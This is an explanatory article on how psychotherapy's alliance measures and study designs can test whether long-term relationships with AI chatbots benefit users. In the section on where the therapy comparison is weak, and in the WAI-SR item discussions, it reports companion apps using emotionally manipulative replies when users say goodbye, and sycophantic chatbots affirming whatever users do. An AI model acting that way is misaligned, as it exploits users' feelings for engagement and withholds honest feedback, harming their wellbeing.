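# Measuring whether long-term relationships with AI benefit users, with methods from psychotherapy research

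## What an alliance is, and what would count as benefit

Many people now have relationships with AI systems that last months or years. Some of these relationships are with AI companions, chatbots designed or used mainly for company, friendship or romance, such as Replika or Character.ai. Others are with AI assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people may have first used for help with a task. Psychotherapy researchers have studied a similar situation since the 1970s, in which a client meets a helper regularly, comes to trust the helper, and may or may not get better. They call the collaborative relationship between client and helper the alliance. They have developed questionnaires to measure it and study designs to test whether it helps, and much of that work applies to relationships with AI.

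Estimates of how many people use AI in this way vary with the wording of the question. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults. A third (33%) had used AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) had used general-purpose assistants, and only 5% had used a product made for companionship. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives lower figures, with 10% of adults using chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports 27% of American adults who use the internet, but that includes people who had used a chatbot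 only for amusement.

Of that last group, 39% agreed that AI understands them better than most people do. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, found that 48% had been interacting with AI for one to two years, and 17% for three years or more.

If a user says after about two years with an AI that it understands her better than anyone does, that is good evidence of how the relationship feels to her. To know whether the relationship has helped her, a researcher would need a measure of her life or health that does not depend on her opinion of the AI, such as her level of depression or the time she spends with other people. The researcher would need that measure from before the relationship began and from now, along with an estimate of what it would be now if she had spent the two years differently.

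### Goals, tasks and bonds

The usual definition of the alliance comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin, whose paper *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979) restated an idea from psychoanalysis to fit any therapy. He defined an alliance as a bond, a set of tasks, and agreement on goals. Bordin proposed that the strength of the alliance would matter more for change than the type of therapy, but conceded that there was as yet little direct evidence for this.

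Agreement on goals means that client and therapist are trying to bring about the same change. In psychoanalysis, the client has to accept that some of the trouble comes from their own ways of thinking, feeling and acting, and that the treatment will examine these. Bordin pointed out that a person going hungry has no reason to accept such a goal. A user who has moved to a new city might tell an AI assistant that she wants friends there by summer, and the assistant might return to that goal in later conversations.

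Tasks are what the two parties do to reach their goals. A behaviour therapist may ask a client to keep a daily record of when he gave way or stood up for himself, and in what circumstances. Bordin thought such a task would work only to the extent that the therapist could connect it to the client's own sense of what was wrong. The new arrival in the city might draft an invitation to a colleague with the assistant's help, and then send it. Similar uses are already common. In the American survey, 53% of the users said they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people.

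The bond is the trust and attachment between the two. Bonds differ in kind as well as in strength. Bordin argued that a therapist who hands over a form to fill in has a different bond with the patient than one who shares his or her own feelings. He also expected liking and disliking to matter more when two people plan to meet three or more times a week for several years than when they will part within three months. Talking with an AI every day for two years is closer to the longer relationship. A user who tells a chatbot about a fear she has kept from her family is showing trust, and 39% of the American users said they had told AI things they would not tell other people.

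*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes a conversation, adapted from the fifth session of a therapy for anxiety, in which the client and therapist negotiate all of this at once. The client calls the therapist the expert and asks to be told what to do. The therapist declines and says they need a common understanding of the situation first. The client then admits that he finds his thought diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks whether he means the diary or the thoughts in it, and the client gradually explains that he is afraid of what an honest look at his wilder younger self might do to his settled life. He is also unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. The client had doubts about the task, and the therapist found out why before continuing with it. A chatbot trained to please might have dropped the diary or praised the client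 for his frankness, and he might have rated that conversation just as highly.

Researchers usually measure the alliance by asking the client, and with chatbot users they most often use a 12-item questionnaire called the WAI-SR. These self-reports measure the *felt alliance*, the person's own rating of the relationship, rather than the relationship's effects on that person.

### Where the comparison with therapy is weak

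Bordin defined the alliance as a relationship between a person who seeks change and a person who offers to help bring it about. In a footnote, he allowed that the idea might extend to situations where nobody is seeking change, such as a prison, where staff and inmates typically reach an understanding that gets everyone through with as little upset as possible. Some relationships with AI companions may be closer to this than to therapy. If a user wants pleasant company in the evenings and an app supplies it, there is complete agreement on the goal, but that gives no reason to expect that anything in the user's life will improve.

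Therapy is also supposed to end. Under an American Psychological Association rule quoted by The Trust, which insures psychologists, psychologists end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. The firm behind a companion app is under no such professional rule and has a commercial reason to keep the relationship going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that many of these apps promise relational benefits and have session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms. In the paper's audit of how apps reply when a user says goodbye, more than a third of the replies used emotionally manipulative tactics, according to a Harvard Alumni summary. The Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that such tactics raised engagement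 after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. This evidence is about companion apps, whereas most of the British users in Kirk and colleagues' sample confided in general-purpose assistants.

Therapists are trained to question a client's beliefs and habits. This sometimes damages the alliance for a while, and repairing the damage can itself do good. Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, argues that present chatbots flatter users and avoid challenging them, so agreement on goals becomes a mirroring of the user's goals, and the bond becomes a perception of being in tune. Brünahl concludes that researchers should not use alliance questionnaires on chatbots until the systems can challenge a user and repair the resulting damage to the alliance.

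The argument does not fully support that conclusion. Brünahl holds that genuine agreement requires some earlier disagreement, yet a client who arrives wanting exactly what the therapist offers has surely agreed to it. Researchers can also test whether a high score on an alliance questionnaire predicts improvement among chatbot users, but only if they keep giving the questionnaire. The warning does apply to interpreting the scores, because a chatbot may be rated highly when there has been no friction with the user, while a therapist's high rating may come from a relationship that has survived some.

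Most friendships also lack these features of therapy. Friends rarely agree on an aim, set no end date and hold no licence, and people don't consider friendship worthless because of it. The missing features therefore don't make a relationship with an AI harmful, but they do affect whether anyone notices when the relationship is doing no good. In therapy somebody has a duty to notice, and a friend may notice too, or get tired and say so. With a companion app, there may be nobody who notices unless the user works it out alone or a researcher measures it.

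### Liking it, feeling understood, using it, being better off

Reports on AI relationships often conflate four things: whether users like the AI, whether they feel understood by it, how much they use it, and whether they are better off. Kirk and colleagues distinguished them in their trial. After every conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the AI was. Each week, they reported how far they felt understood and how sad they were when the conversations ended. Because the trial's schedule fixed the amount of use, the researchers instead asked whether participants wanted more, including whether they intended to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connectedness and general wellbeing separately, before and after the month. These measures did not all change in the same way.

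Someone may like a chatbot because it is funny, or feel understood by one because it agrees with everything, without benefiting from it. In the American survey, 77% of the users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, and 35% said that it at times agrees with them too much. A user who feels better at the end of a conversation may also be no less lonely a year later.

Amount of use is the hardest of the four to interpret. A person may talk to an AI every day because it helps, or because of dependence, meaning a continued or growing need for the AI that is out of proportion to the enjoyment and benefit they get from it. A fall in use is just as ambiguous. The woman who moved to a new city may stop opening the app because she is out with her new friends. In therapy that would count as a good ending, but she would look like a lost customer in the company's usage data.

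The statement that an AI "understands me better than most people" compares the AI with people, so a user can come to agree with it because the AI has got better at understanding her or because the people around her have drifted away. Rainie and Husser found that 55% of the heaviest users agreed with the statement, against 12% of the lightest. Feeling understood may lead people to use AI more, or long use may produce the feeling. Loneliness could also cause both. The same tables provide weak evidence for this, since 53% of the least sociable respondents agreed, against 30% of the most sociable. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these explanations.

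### Better off than what?

The benefit of using an AI is the difference between a person's outcome and the outcome the same person would have had without it. Suppose a user scores 60 on a 0-to-100 loneliness scale when she starts confiding in an AI, and 50 two years later. She is less lonely, but the 10-point drop doesn't by itself show that the AI helped, because people tend to seek comfort when they are at a low point, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway.

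The size of the benefit therefore depends on what "otherwise" means. Suppose she would have reached 55 with no new source of support, 50 with a diary, and 42 with a friend she saw every week. Then the AI has left her 5 points better off than no new support would have, no better or worse off than the diary would have, and 8 points worse off than the friend would have. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any real study, and it is one reason two sound studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

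The right alternative to compare against depends on who is asking. A user wondering whether to stop would compare the AI with whatever would fill the time instead. A health service may want a comparison with a therapist, or with the waiting list if that is what its patients would otherwise get. Brünahl cites research that even in high-income countries only 27% of people with depression receive treatment that meets minimal standards, so for many users a therapist is not a realistic alternative. A developer choosing between two versions of a model would compare them with each other, which could show which one is better for users but not whether either is better than nothing.

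### The statistics in plain words

Researchers cannot observe how a person's life would have gone otherwise, so they estimate it from other people. The simplest studies look for a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together. At 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and at 1 one rises exactly in step with the other. Flückiger and colleagues put the correlation between the alliance and the outcome of face-to-face therapy at 0.278. Squaring that number shows that about 8% of the differences in outcome go along with differences in the alliance. Researchers cannot tell from a correlation alone which of the two is the cause, or whether some third thing causes both.

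To test whether the AI itself affects people, researchers use *random assignment*. A computer randomly assigns each participant either to the AI or to the *control group*, which gets the alternative. Because the assignment doesn't depend on anything about the participants, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. A later difference between them is then due to either the AI or chance. This is a difference between averages, so some people may have gained while others lost.

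Studies use different questionnaires, so they often express the size of an effect in *standard deviations* (SD), the usual spread of scores on a scale. An improvement of 0.5 SD would move a person from the middle of the range to ahead of about 69% of people, while 0.06 SD would move them ahead of only about 52%. Researchers put a *confidence interval* around each estimate to show how much chance in the selection of participants could have affected it. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 studies out of 100. In the American survey, the margin of error was 3.68 percentage points, so the share who feel better understood by AI, estimated at 39%, could be anywhere from about 35% to 43%. The interval does not account for errors caused by a badly worded question or an unsuitable control group.

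Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI about either emotional matters or British politics for a month. Emotional health ended up 0.06 SD lower in the group that talked about emotions (interval −0.11 to −0.01), which suggests that these conversations were very slightly harmful compared with talking about politics. There was no detectable difference between the same group and people who had talked to the AI only once (0.01 SD, interval −0.04 to 0.07). The first comparison is more trustworthy because people were not randomly assigned to have either one conversation or a month of them. Neither comparison tested talking to an AI against keeping a diary or talking to a friend or therapist.

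## Questionnaires for the relationship, dependence and wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues found the difference of 0.06 SD by comparing answers to questionnaires. Much of what researchers know about relationships with AI comes from questionnaires, so it matters which questions people answered and whether those questions mean the same thing when the partner is a machine.

### The Working Alliance Inventory

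The psychologists Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) in 1989. They wrote its 36 items to match Bordin's theory, with separate sets for goals, tasks and the bond. Other researchers soon cut it to 12 items, and a later revision, the WAI-SR, also has 12. According to *The Working Alliance Inventory's Measurement Properties* (Paap, Karel and colleagues, 2022), the revision represents the three parts of the alliance better than the earlier versions did, partly because it has no negatively worded items. But without such items, people who tend to agree with any statement will score high, and the WAI-SR probably can't distinguish them from people who have a strong alliance.

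The WAI-SR measures three parts of the alliance (goals, tasks and the bond) with four items each. Clients rate how often each statement is true, from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always). Researchers average the four answers for each part to get its score, and average all 12 to get the total. To adapt the scale for chatbot users, they usually just replace "therapist" with the chatbot's name.

Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which gets closer to 1 the more people's answers to different items rise and fall together. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (2026), one of the latest studies to use the WAI-SR with an AI, reports that the scale's alpha is generally above 0.80. Alpha can be lower for a single part of the scale, such as the goal items, for which it was 0.66 in *Treatment provision for adults with ADHD during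 the COVID-19 pandemic*.

Alpha can also be used to estimate the typical error in one person's score, which is the SD multiplied by √(1 − alpha). Users of the therapy app Woebot had an SD of 0.81 and an alpha of 0.89, so the typical error was 0.81 × √0.11, or about 0.27. A user who scored 3.4 could therefore have had a true score from about 2.9 to 3.9. A high alpha shows only that answers to the items are correlated, which would also be true of twelve questions about how pleasant a chatbot is.

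### Weaknesses known from therapy

Therapy researchers have never agreed on one way to measure the alliance. Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 measures in the studies they pooled, and even the main ones share less than half of their variance, so two scales may rank the same two clients in opposite orders. Yet Bouchard (2018), in *Assessment of the Therapeutic Alliance Scales*, found that no measure predicts the outcome of therapy better than the rest. Each may measure a different part of a good relationship, or they may all measure something simpler, like the client's general satisfaction.

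Even so, about 70% of alliance studies use the WAI, according to Meier (2023) in *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research*, who warns that findings will partly reflect the quirks of a single self-report test. But Paap and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of the WAI's measurement properties and found 44 versions, with five-point, six-point, seven-point and sliding scales. Researchers cannot directly compare a score on the five-point version with one on the seven-point version, as *The Relationship Between Therapeutic Alliance, Early Symptom Change, and Outcome* points out. Chatbot studies have added to the variety. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (2025) used six items with answers from 1 to 6.

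Paap and colleagues found the evidence on measurement properties lacking for most of the studies. Meier, summarizing the review, lists gaps in areas including content validity (whether the items cover what matters in an alliance and make sense to the people answering), factor structure and reliability. On factor structure, some studies find Bordin's three parts in the data, while others find only two because clients' answers about goals and tasks are too closely related to separate. Evidence also conflicts on whether the WAI can be distinguished from measures of other things.

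The scale has two further problems that matter for chatbots. Average scores are high in most studies, which leaves little room to register a better relationship. Ratings also depend on how satisfied clients are with the treatment and whether their symptoms have already improved, so a high rating may be a result of improvement rather than a cause of it. Scores do correlate modestly with outcomes in therapy, but the scale is a rough instrument, and small differences between averages deserve little weight.

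### Woebot and Wysa

The first large study of chatbot users came from the company behind Woebot. The app offered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on habits of thought and behaviour, in scripted chats of 5 to 10 minutes a day. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy et al., 2021) analysed 36,070 users who had answered the WAI-SR within five days of first opening the app. Their average total score was 3.36, with 3.84 for the bond, 3.25 for goals and 2.99 for tasks. The paper compares the bond score with averages of 4.0 from individual CBT and 3.8 from group CBT.

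The analysis includes only about a fifth of the 177,212 eligible Woebot users. People who disliked the app had little reason to stay and fill in a questionnaire about it. The clients in the human studies had been in therapy for two to eight weeks when they answered, whereas the Woebot users' answers were closer to a first impression. Four of the five authors worked for the company that makes Woebot and held stock options in it.

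The answers to single items are more informative than the total. Users gave their highest rating (4.20) to the statement about mutual respect and their lowest (2.53) to the one about having become clearer on how they might change. The low rating doesn't prove failure, because five days is early to expect much change. But the results show that users can rate a bond highly before they benefit much from it.

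*Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar study of Wysa, an app in which users type freely but receive replies written in advance by the company's staff. The researchers invited 67,215 new users, and their sample was the 1,205 who agreed, finished the questionnaires and showed signs of anxiety or depression. The average total was 3.64, and the bond score was 3.98. Three days later, 226 of them (about one in 300 of those invited) answered again, with an average of 3.75. The researchers found no statistically significant change between the two assessments, although they conclude in the abstract that scores improved over time.

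Wysa's bond score also looks close to that of human therapists, but the human comparison groups were small. The average of 4.0 came from 88 outpatients, and the average of 3.8 came from 26 members of group therapy. Neither company's paper tested the difference statistically.

In both studies the chatbot itself asked the questions, which probably raised the scores. In an experiment published in 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney found that people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered elsewhere. Researchers can avoid this by sending the questionnaire separately and telling users that the company won't see their answers.

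Both studies are now dated, since neither app generated its own replies. Later studies of generative chatbots have also found high ratings, including a 2025 trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed users of Clare, a large language model chatbot that people could call or text. An earlier report on the same users gave an average WAI-SR score of 3.76. Of 348 active users, 53 met the requirements for the four-week analysis and 21 for the eight-week one.

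The 21 people who stayed had not started with an especially strong felt alliance. Their early average was 2.91, compared with 3.20 among the 53. Within the group of 53, people who sent more messages tended to rate the alliance lower (correlations from −0.28 to −0.36), and alliance scores had little connection with depression, anxiety, loneliness or social anxiety (no correlation stronger than 0.20). These figures are imprecise because the groups were so small, but they suggest that a company cannot infer the strength of the relationship from its usage data, or users' health from the strength of the relationship.

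### Three items from the WAI-SR

One bond item is about whether the therapist likes the client. Therapists like some clients more than others, and clients look for signs of it. Woebot's scripts reminded users that it was not a person, yet their average answer was 3.89. One user might choose "always" because the messages are friendly, and another "seldom" because software doesn't like anyone, even after identical conversations. In both the Woebot and the Wysa data, answers varied most on the items about being liked, appreciated and cared for, out of all 12. Users may have interpreted these items differently, but real differences in how they felt could produce the same spread.

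On another bond item, clients rate whether the therapist still cares about them when they do things the therapist disapproves of. The item makes sense only if the therapist has standards and the client has some idea of when he has fallen short of them. A client who has missed two sessions and started drinking again can find out whether the therapist still cares. A sycophantic chatbot affirms whatever the user does, so this situation never arises, though the user may still give a high rating. Woebot users averaged 3.54 on this item and Wysa users 3.86, after at most five days.

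A goal item is about whether the client and therapist agree on what the client should work on. Their agreement means little unless the therapist is able to disagree. Suppose the woman who has moved to a new city tells an assistant that her problem is her dull colleagues, and the assistant accepts this and helps her write complaints about them. She could truthfully report full agreement, while a therapist might have asked why she turned down three invitations from those colleagues. The item also suits only clients who are working on something, so a man who chats with a companion app for fun might reasonably answer "seldom".

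### Why 3.5 may not equal 3.5

Psychologists use the term *measurement invariance* for the requirement that a questionnaire work in the same way in two groups. The usual statistical model treats the answer to an item as the sum of three parts:

answer = starting level + (strength × alliance) + error

The strength is how much the answer rises when the alliance improves by one point. The starting level reflects everything that raises or lowers the answer regardless of the alliance, such as a chatbot never being late, tired or rude.

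As an invented example, suppose the strength is 1 for both partners, but the item on mutual respect has a starting level of 0.5 for therapists and 1.2 for chatbots. An average answer of 3.5 then corresponds to an alliance of 3.0 with a therapist (3.5 − 0.5) but only 2.3 with a chatbot (3.5 − 1.2). The starting level could instead be lower for chatbots if people hesitate to credit a machine with respect.

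To test for invariance, researchers give the same questionnaire to people rating a chatbot and people rating a therapist. They then check in turn whether the items cluster in the same way in both groups, whether each item is as strongly related to the alliance, and whether people with the same level of alliance give the same answers on average. Comparing the average score for chatbots with the average for therapists requires all three. Testing whether chatbot users with higher scores do better than other chatbot users requires much less, because they are all rating a chatbot. The WAI-SR may therefore be useful for research on AI even if the claim of "human-level bonds" is unfounded.

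Luo, Bugatti and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*. They randomly assigned 145 adults to use an online self-help program alone, or with weekly text or video messages from a clinician. They first cut their questionnaire, the 12-item Agnew Relationship Measure, to the four items that experts and users had judged relevant: feeling friendly towards the program, having confidence in it, being able to express oneself openly to it, and finding it supportive. One of the discarded items was about whether the clinician seems bored or impatient, which makes little sense for a program.

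Those four items passed the test across all three groups. This supports using them to compare self-help programs with and without human support, though groups of 44 to 57 people are small for detecting a failure. The result doesn't show how chatbots compare with therapists, because all the participants rated the same program.

### Scales for digital relationships

Some researchers now speak of a *digital therapeutic alliance* between a person and an app or chatbot. In *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies and knew of no standard definition. They proposed one that adds user engagement, and whatever helps or hinders the treatment, to Bordin's goals, tasks and bond. Including engagement seems a mistake when measuring benefit. If heavy use counts towards a good alliance, an app that is hard to put down has a better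 alliance by definition.

The two best-known digital scales are adapted from older ones. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI) has six items, two for each of Bordin's three parts of the alliance. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which 1 means strong agreement, so a lower score is better, which can mislead readers. The Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) has 25 items on bond, partnership, confidence, openness and the client's initiative. Brünahl and colleagues consider it particularly promising, partly because its makers removed some of the original items and added new ones rather than just replacing "therapist" with "app".

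Critics cited in *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* (2025) argue that both scales still miss what is distinctive about relationships with technology. The paper also notes that the connection between alliance and clinical outcomes remains unclear for self-guided apps. A newer scale, the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory, addresses the critics' objection with items on specifically digital features. *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory* (2025) explains that the scale includes these alongside conventional items so that researchers can check which items are associated with better outcomes.

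Xu and colleagues asked people to describe the relationship in their own words instead of using an alliance questionnaire. Their 26 participants, all university students, used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, saved screenshots of moments that mattered to them and gave weekly interviews. Eighteen reported a bond or a "light bond" with at least one of the chatbots. Participants differed on whether they or the chatbot should lead the conversation, and some valued being able to type freely. The quality of the advice, privacy and freedom from judgement also mattered. The WAI-SR has no items on control of the conversation or on privacy, so it would miss some of the reasons these students gave for bonding or not bonding.

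The same group then looked for the factors underlying such answers in *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (2026), a four-week study of 56 people who used Wysa and another CBT chatbot, Youper. The study found two factors, emotional support and help with goals, according to the summary on the CHI 2026 map, a website that reviews papers from a human-computer interaction conference. Trust and satisfaction correlated with these factors but did not independently predict the relationship. The result resembles those of the therapy studies in which goals and tasks merge, leaving two factors instead of three. But the questionnaire is exploratory and neither chatbot had a memory, so the results may not apply to companions that remember a user's life for years.

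All these scales rely on what users say about the relationship. In *Toward Alliance-Aware Evaluation of AI-Mediated Mental Health Interactions*, Zhu, Rupani and Chen (2026) propose measuring it from the conversation instead, by tracking emotional attunement and agreement on goals from one turn to the next. They outlined the method using transcripts of psychiatrists talking with patients and built an early prototype. Such a measure might detect that a chatbot never disagrees. It would still need testing against outcomes, because an attentive conversation can leave a person no better off.

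### Attachment and dependence

Alliance scales don't measure whether a person could do without the helper. For that, researchers have borrowed questionnaires from research on attachment, close relationships and addiction.

The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS), which Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio published in 2025, comes from attachment research and has two dimensions. People high in *attachment anxiety* want emotional reassurance from the AI and worry about not getting it, while people high in *attachment avoidance* are uncomfortable with closeness to it. In research on human couples, low scores on both dimensions indicate a secure attachment. That interpretation is doubtful for AI, because someone who uses a chatbot only to fix spreadsheets and has no attachment to it might also score low on both.

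Scales of affective dependence come from research on people who feel unable to cope without a partner. In a 2025 trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI applied a nine-item scale of this type to a chatbot instead of a person. They also used a scale of problematic ChatGPT use. Problematic-use scales generally cover signs also seen in problem gambling and gaming, such as constant preoccupation, failed attempts to cut down and trouble at work or home.

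A critical review published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026 questions, with good reason, whether the bonds in these studies amount to attachment or addiction. In attachment theory, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to be near, turns to in distress, relies on as a secure base and grieves to lose. Agreeing that a chatbot is comforting meets only part of this definition. Addiction usually involves impaired control and continuing despite serious harm, and a high score on a questionnaire given once does not establish either.

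The doubt is about the labels, though, and people can have a problem that fits neither. A user who spends four hours a night with a companion, enjoys it less than she used to and has stopped answering her sister's calls is worth worrying about even if she doesn't meet the criteria for addiction. But a man with severe social anxiety who rehearses every phone call with an assistant may say he couldn't manage without it and yet be making more calls than ever.

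To detect dependence, researchers have to measure how much a person needs the AI, and also whether the person enjoys it and benefits from it, as Kirk and colleagues did. A scale of need alone does not show whether the need exceeds the enjoyment and benefit.

### Measuring the person's life

The most common outcome scales come from medicine. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) has nine items, each scored from 0 to 3, on how often a person has had symptoms of depression such as low mood and poor sleep in the past two weeks. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven items. Chatbot studies often use very short versions, and the Woebot study had only two items on depression. These scales detect illness well but are less suited to the many AI users who aren't ill, since someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 2 out of 27 has almost no room to improve.

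The WHO-5, a wellbeing index from the World Health Organization, avoids part of this problem by asking about positive states. People rate their mood, energy and interest in daily life over the past two weeks, which gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or below suggests possible depression. Xu and colleagues gave it to their students every two weeks and found that both low and high scorers had formed bonds with the chatbots.

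Companion apps most often promise to reduce loneliness. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has versions with 20, 8 and 3 items. In the shortest, people rate how often they feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, or feel isolated from others. The companionship item is hard to interpret for AI users. A woman who talks to Replika every evening might answer that she no longer lacks companionship, though she sees nobody from one week to the next. If she really feels less lonely, that is a benefit and shouldn't be dismissed, but it is different from the benefit of having friends who could, for example, drive her to hospital.

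For this reason, researchers should pair a loneliness scale with a measure of actual contact. The short Lubben Social Network Scale has six items on how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, feels close enough to talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Scores range from 0 to 30, and a score below 12 suggests a risk of isolation. The instructions need to state that AI companions don't count as friends, or some users will include them. Scores also change slowly, so a study of a few weeks may miss *displacement*, in which AI use replaces time with other people. A daily diary, or a few short questions sent to users' phones at random times of day, would show it sooner.

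Chatbot studies tend to neglect functioning as an outcome. A user may feel calmer after talking to a chatbot every night and still be unable to face going to work. The Sheehan Disability Scale, which Luo and colleagues used in their trial, records how far symptoms disrupt work, social life and family life.

A study's apparent findings can depend on which of these scales it uses. Among the 52 Clare users with complete data at four weeks, Schäfer and colleagues found that life satisfaction rose by 6.2 points on a scale from 5 to 35, social anxiety fell by 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 12, and loneliness rose by about half a point on a scale from 3 to 9. The study had no control group, so these changes can't be attributed to Clare. A company or a critic could still publicise whichever result suited them. Researchers guard against this kind of selection in their own work by publicly naming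 their main outcome before they collect any data.

Therapy researchers also use questionnaires about side effects, because even a full set of outcome scales can show that someone has got worse but not whether the helper caused it.

| Instrument | What it measures | Validated for AI users? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAI-SR | Felt agreement on goals and tasks, and felt bond | Only partly: items are consistent, but equivalence with ratings of therapists is unproven | A chatbot that never disagrees can score high |
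| D-WAI | The same three parts, in six items | Made for digital tools, not specifically for generative AI | Keeps the assumptions of the original WAI |
| mARM | Bond, partnership, confidence, openness, initiative | Made for mental health apps; little evidence for generative AI | Contains no measure of whether the user's life improves |
| EHARS | Anxiety and avoidance towards an AI | Built for AI users; evidence is still early | May confuse secure attachment with no attachment |
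| Affective-dependence scales | Feeling unable to cope without the partner | Adapted from human relationships | Cannot separate helpful reliance from harmful need |
| Problematic-use scales | Preoccupation, loss of control, trouble in daily life | Some built for ChatGPT users; evidence is still early | A high score does not establish addiction |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Feeling alone, left out or isolated | Well tested in general, but users may count the AI as company | Can improve with no more human contact |
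| Lubben scale | Number of relatives and friends in contact and available for help | Well tested in older adults; needs an instruction to exclude AI | Slow to change; says little about how good the contact is |
| WHO-5 | Mood, energy and interest in life | Well tested in general; no items about the AI | Does not cover relationships |
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Symptoms of depression and anxiety | Well tested in general; no items about the AI | Little room for improvement in healthy users |
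| Sheehan Disability Scale | Disruption of work, social and family life | Tested in patients; no items about the AI | Less informative for users without symptoms |
| Diary of time with others | Actual contact, day by day | No standard version | Burdensome, so people drop out |

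## Studies that correlate alliance with outcome in therapy

Therapy researchers have mostly tested whether a good alliance helps by looking for a correlation. They ask clients to rate the alliance, usually in the first few weeks, and check at the end of therapy whether those who gave high ratings are doing better than the rest. Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 of these studies, published between 1978 and 2017 and covering more than 30,000 clients, and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. An earlier synthesis from 2011 found about the same correlation, so more studies of this kind are unlikely to change it much.

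To picture a correlation of this size, suppose half of all clients improve, and researchers divide the clients into two equal groups by their alliance ratings. About 64% of the high-alliance group would improve, against 36% of the low-alliance group. This common way of presenting a correlation slightly overstates the difference, because it treats alliance and improvement as either present or absent. If both vary along bell-shaped scales and researchers split each scale in the middle, 59% of the high-alliance group and 41% of the low-alliance group have outcomes in the better half. In either case, many clients do well despite a weak alliance or poorly despite a strong one.

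The correlation was almost the same (0.275) in 23 samples of clients who had therapy over the internet or by email, video or phone. Clients' ratings are apparently related to how they do even when they don't meet a therapist in person, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use alliance questionnaires with chatbots. But most of these treatments were online CBT programs from before generative chatbots, and the clients had signed up to work on a particular problem.

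The correlation also varies between studies. It was about 0.15 among people in treatment for substance use or eating disorders, and between 0.24 and 0.32 for other diagnoses. Since it differs this much between groups of therapy clients, we can't assume it will be 0.28 for people who talk to an AI.

### How the correlation could arise without the alliance helping

Improvement may come first and raise the alliance rating. A client who starts sleeping properly after two sessions has good reason to think well of her therapist at the third, and clients who improve early also tend to finish well. If so, ratings from late in therapy should correlate more strongly with outcome than early ones, and they do (0.30, against 0.22 for ratings from the first five sessions), although any two measurements tend to agree more when they are closer in time.

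Researchers can adjust the correlation between alliance and outcome for early improvement and for how ill clients were at the start. In 66 studies that reported the correlation with and without such adjustments, Flückiger and colleagues found that it was 0.22 with them and 0.25 without. The link also remained after adjustment in Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, which covers 60 samples and 6,061 people. However, researchers can adjust only for what they measured, and individual studies disagree. In *Is the Alliance Really Therapeutic?* (2017), the psychologist Sigal Zilcha-Mano lists several studies in which early improvement predicted later improvement and the alliance did not, and others in which the alliance still made a difference.

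Clients also differ in how easily they get on with people. Clients who trust others readily will probably form a good alliance with a therapist, and may also have friends who help them recover. In one study that Zilcha-Mano describes, the way clients saw other people before treatment explained 32% to 54% of the alliance, depending on the phase of therapy.

Part of an alliance score evidently reflects what the client expected before therapy began. Zilcha-Mano (2025), in *Therapeutic change may begin before the therapist and patient ever meet*, analysed a trial in which 100 people with depression filled in the WAI twice before their first session, describing how they expected therapy to be. Those who expected a better alliance later rated the real one higher. Each one-point rise in expectations between the two questionnaires was associated with about 2 more points of improvement on a depression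 scale over 16 sessions. In an earlier trial, expected alliance was related to later alliance but did not directly predict the outcome, so the finding about improvement needs repeating. Someone who downloads a companion app on a friend's recommendation may also be inclined to rate it highly from the start.

Another problem is that the same person usually rates both the alliance and the outcome. A client who is in a good mood, or who dislikes complaining, may give favourable answers to both questionnaires. This can't fully explain the correlation, which was still 0.22 when outside observers rated the alliance, compared with 0.25 when clients did.

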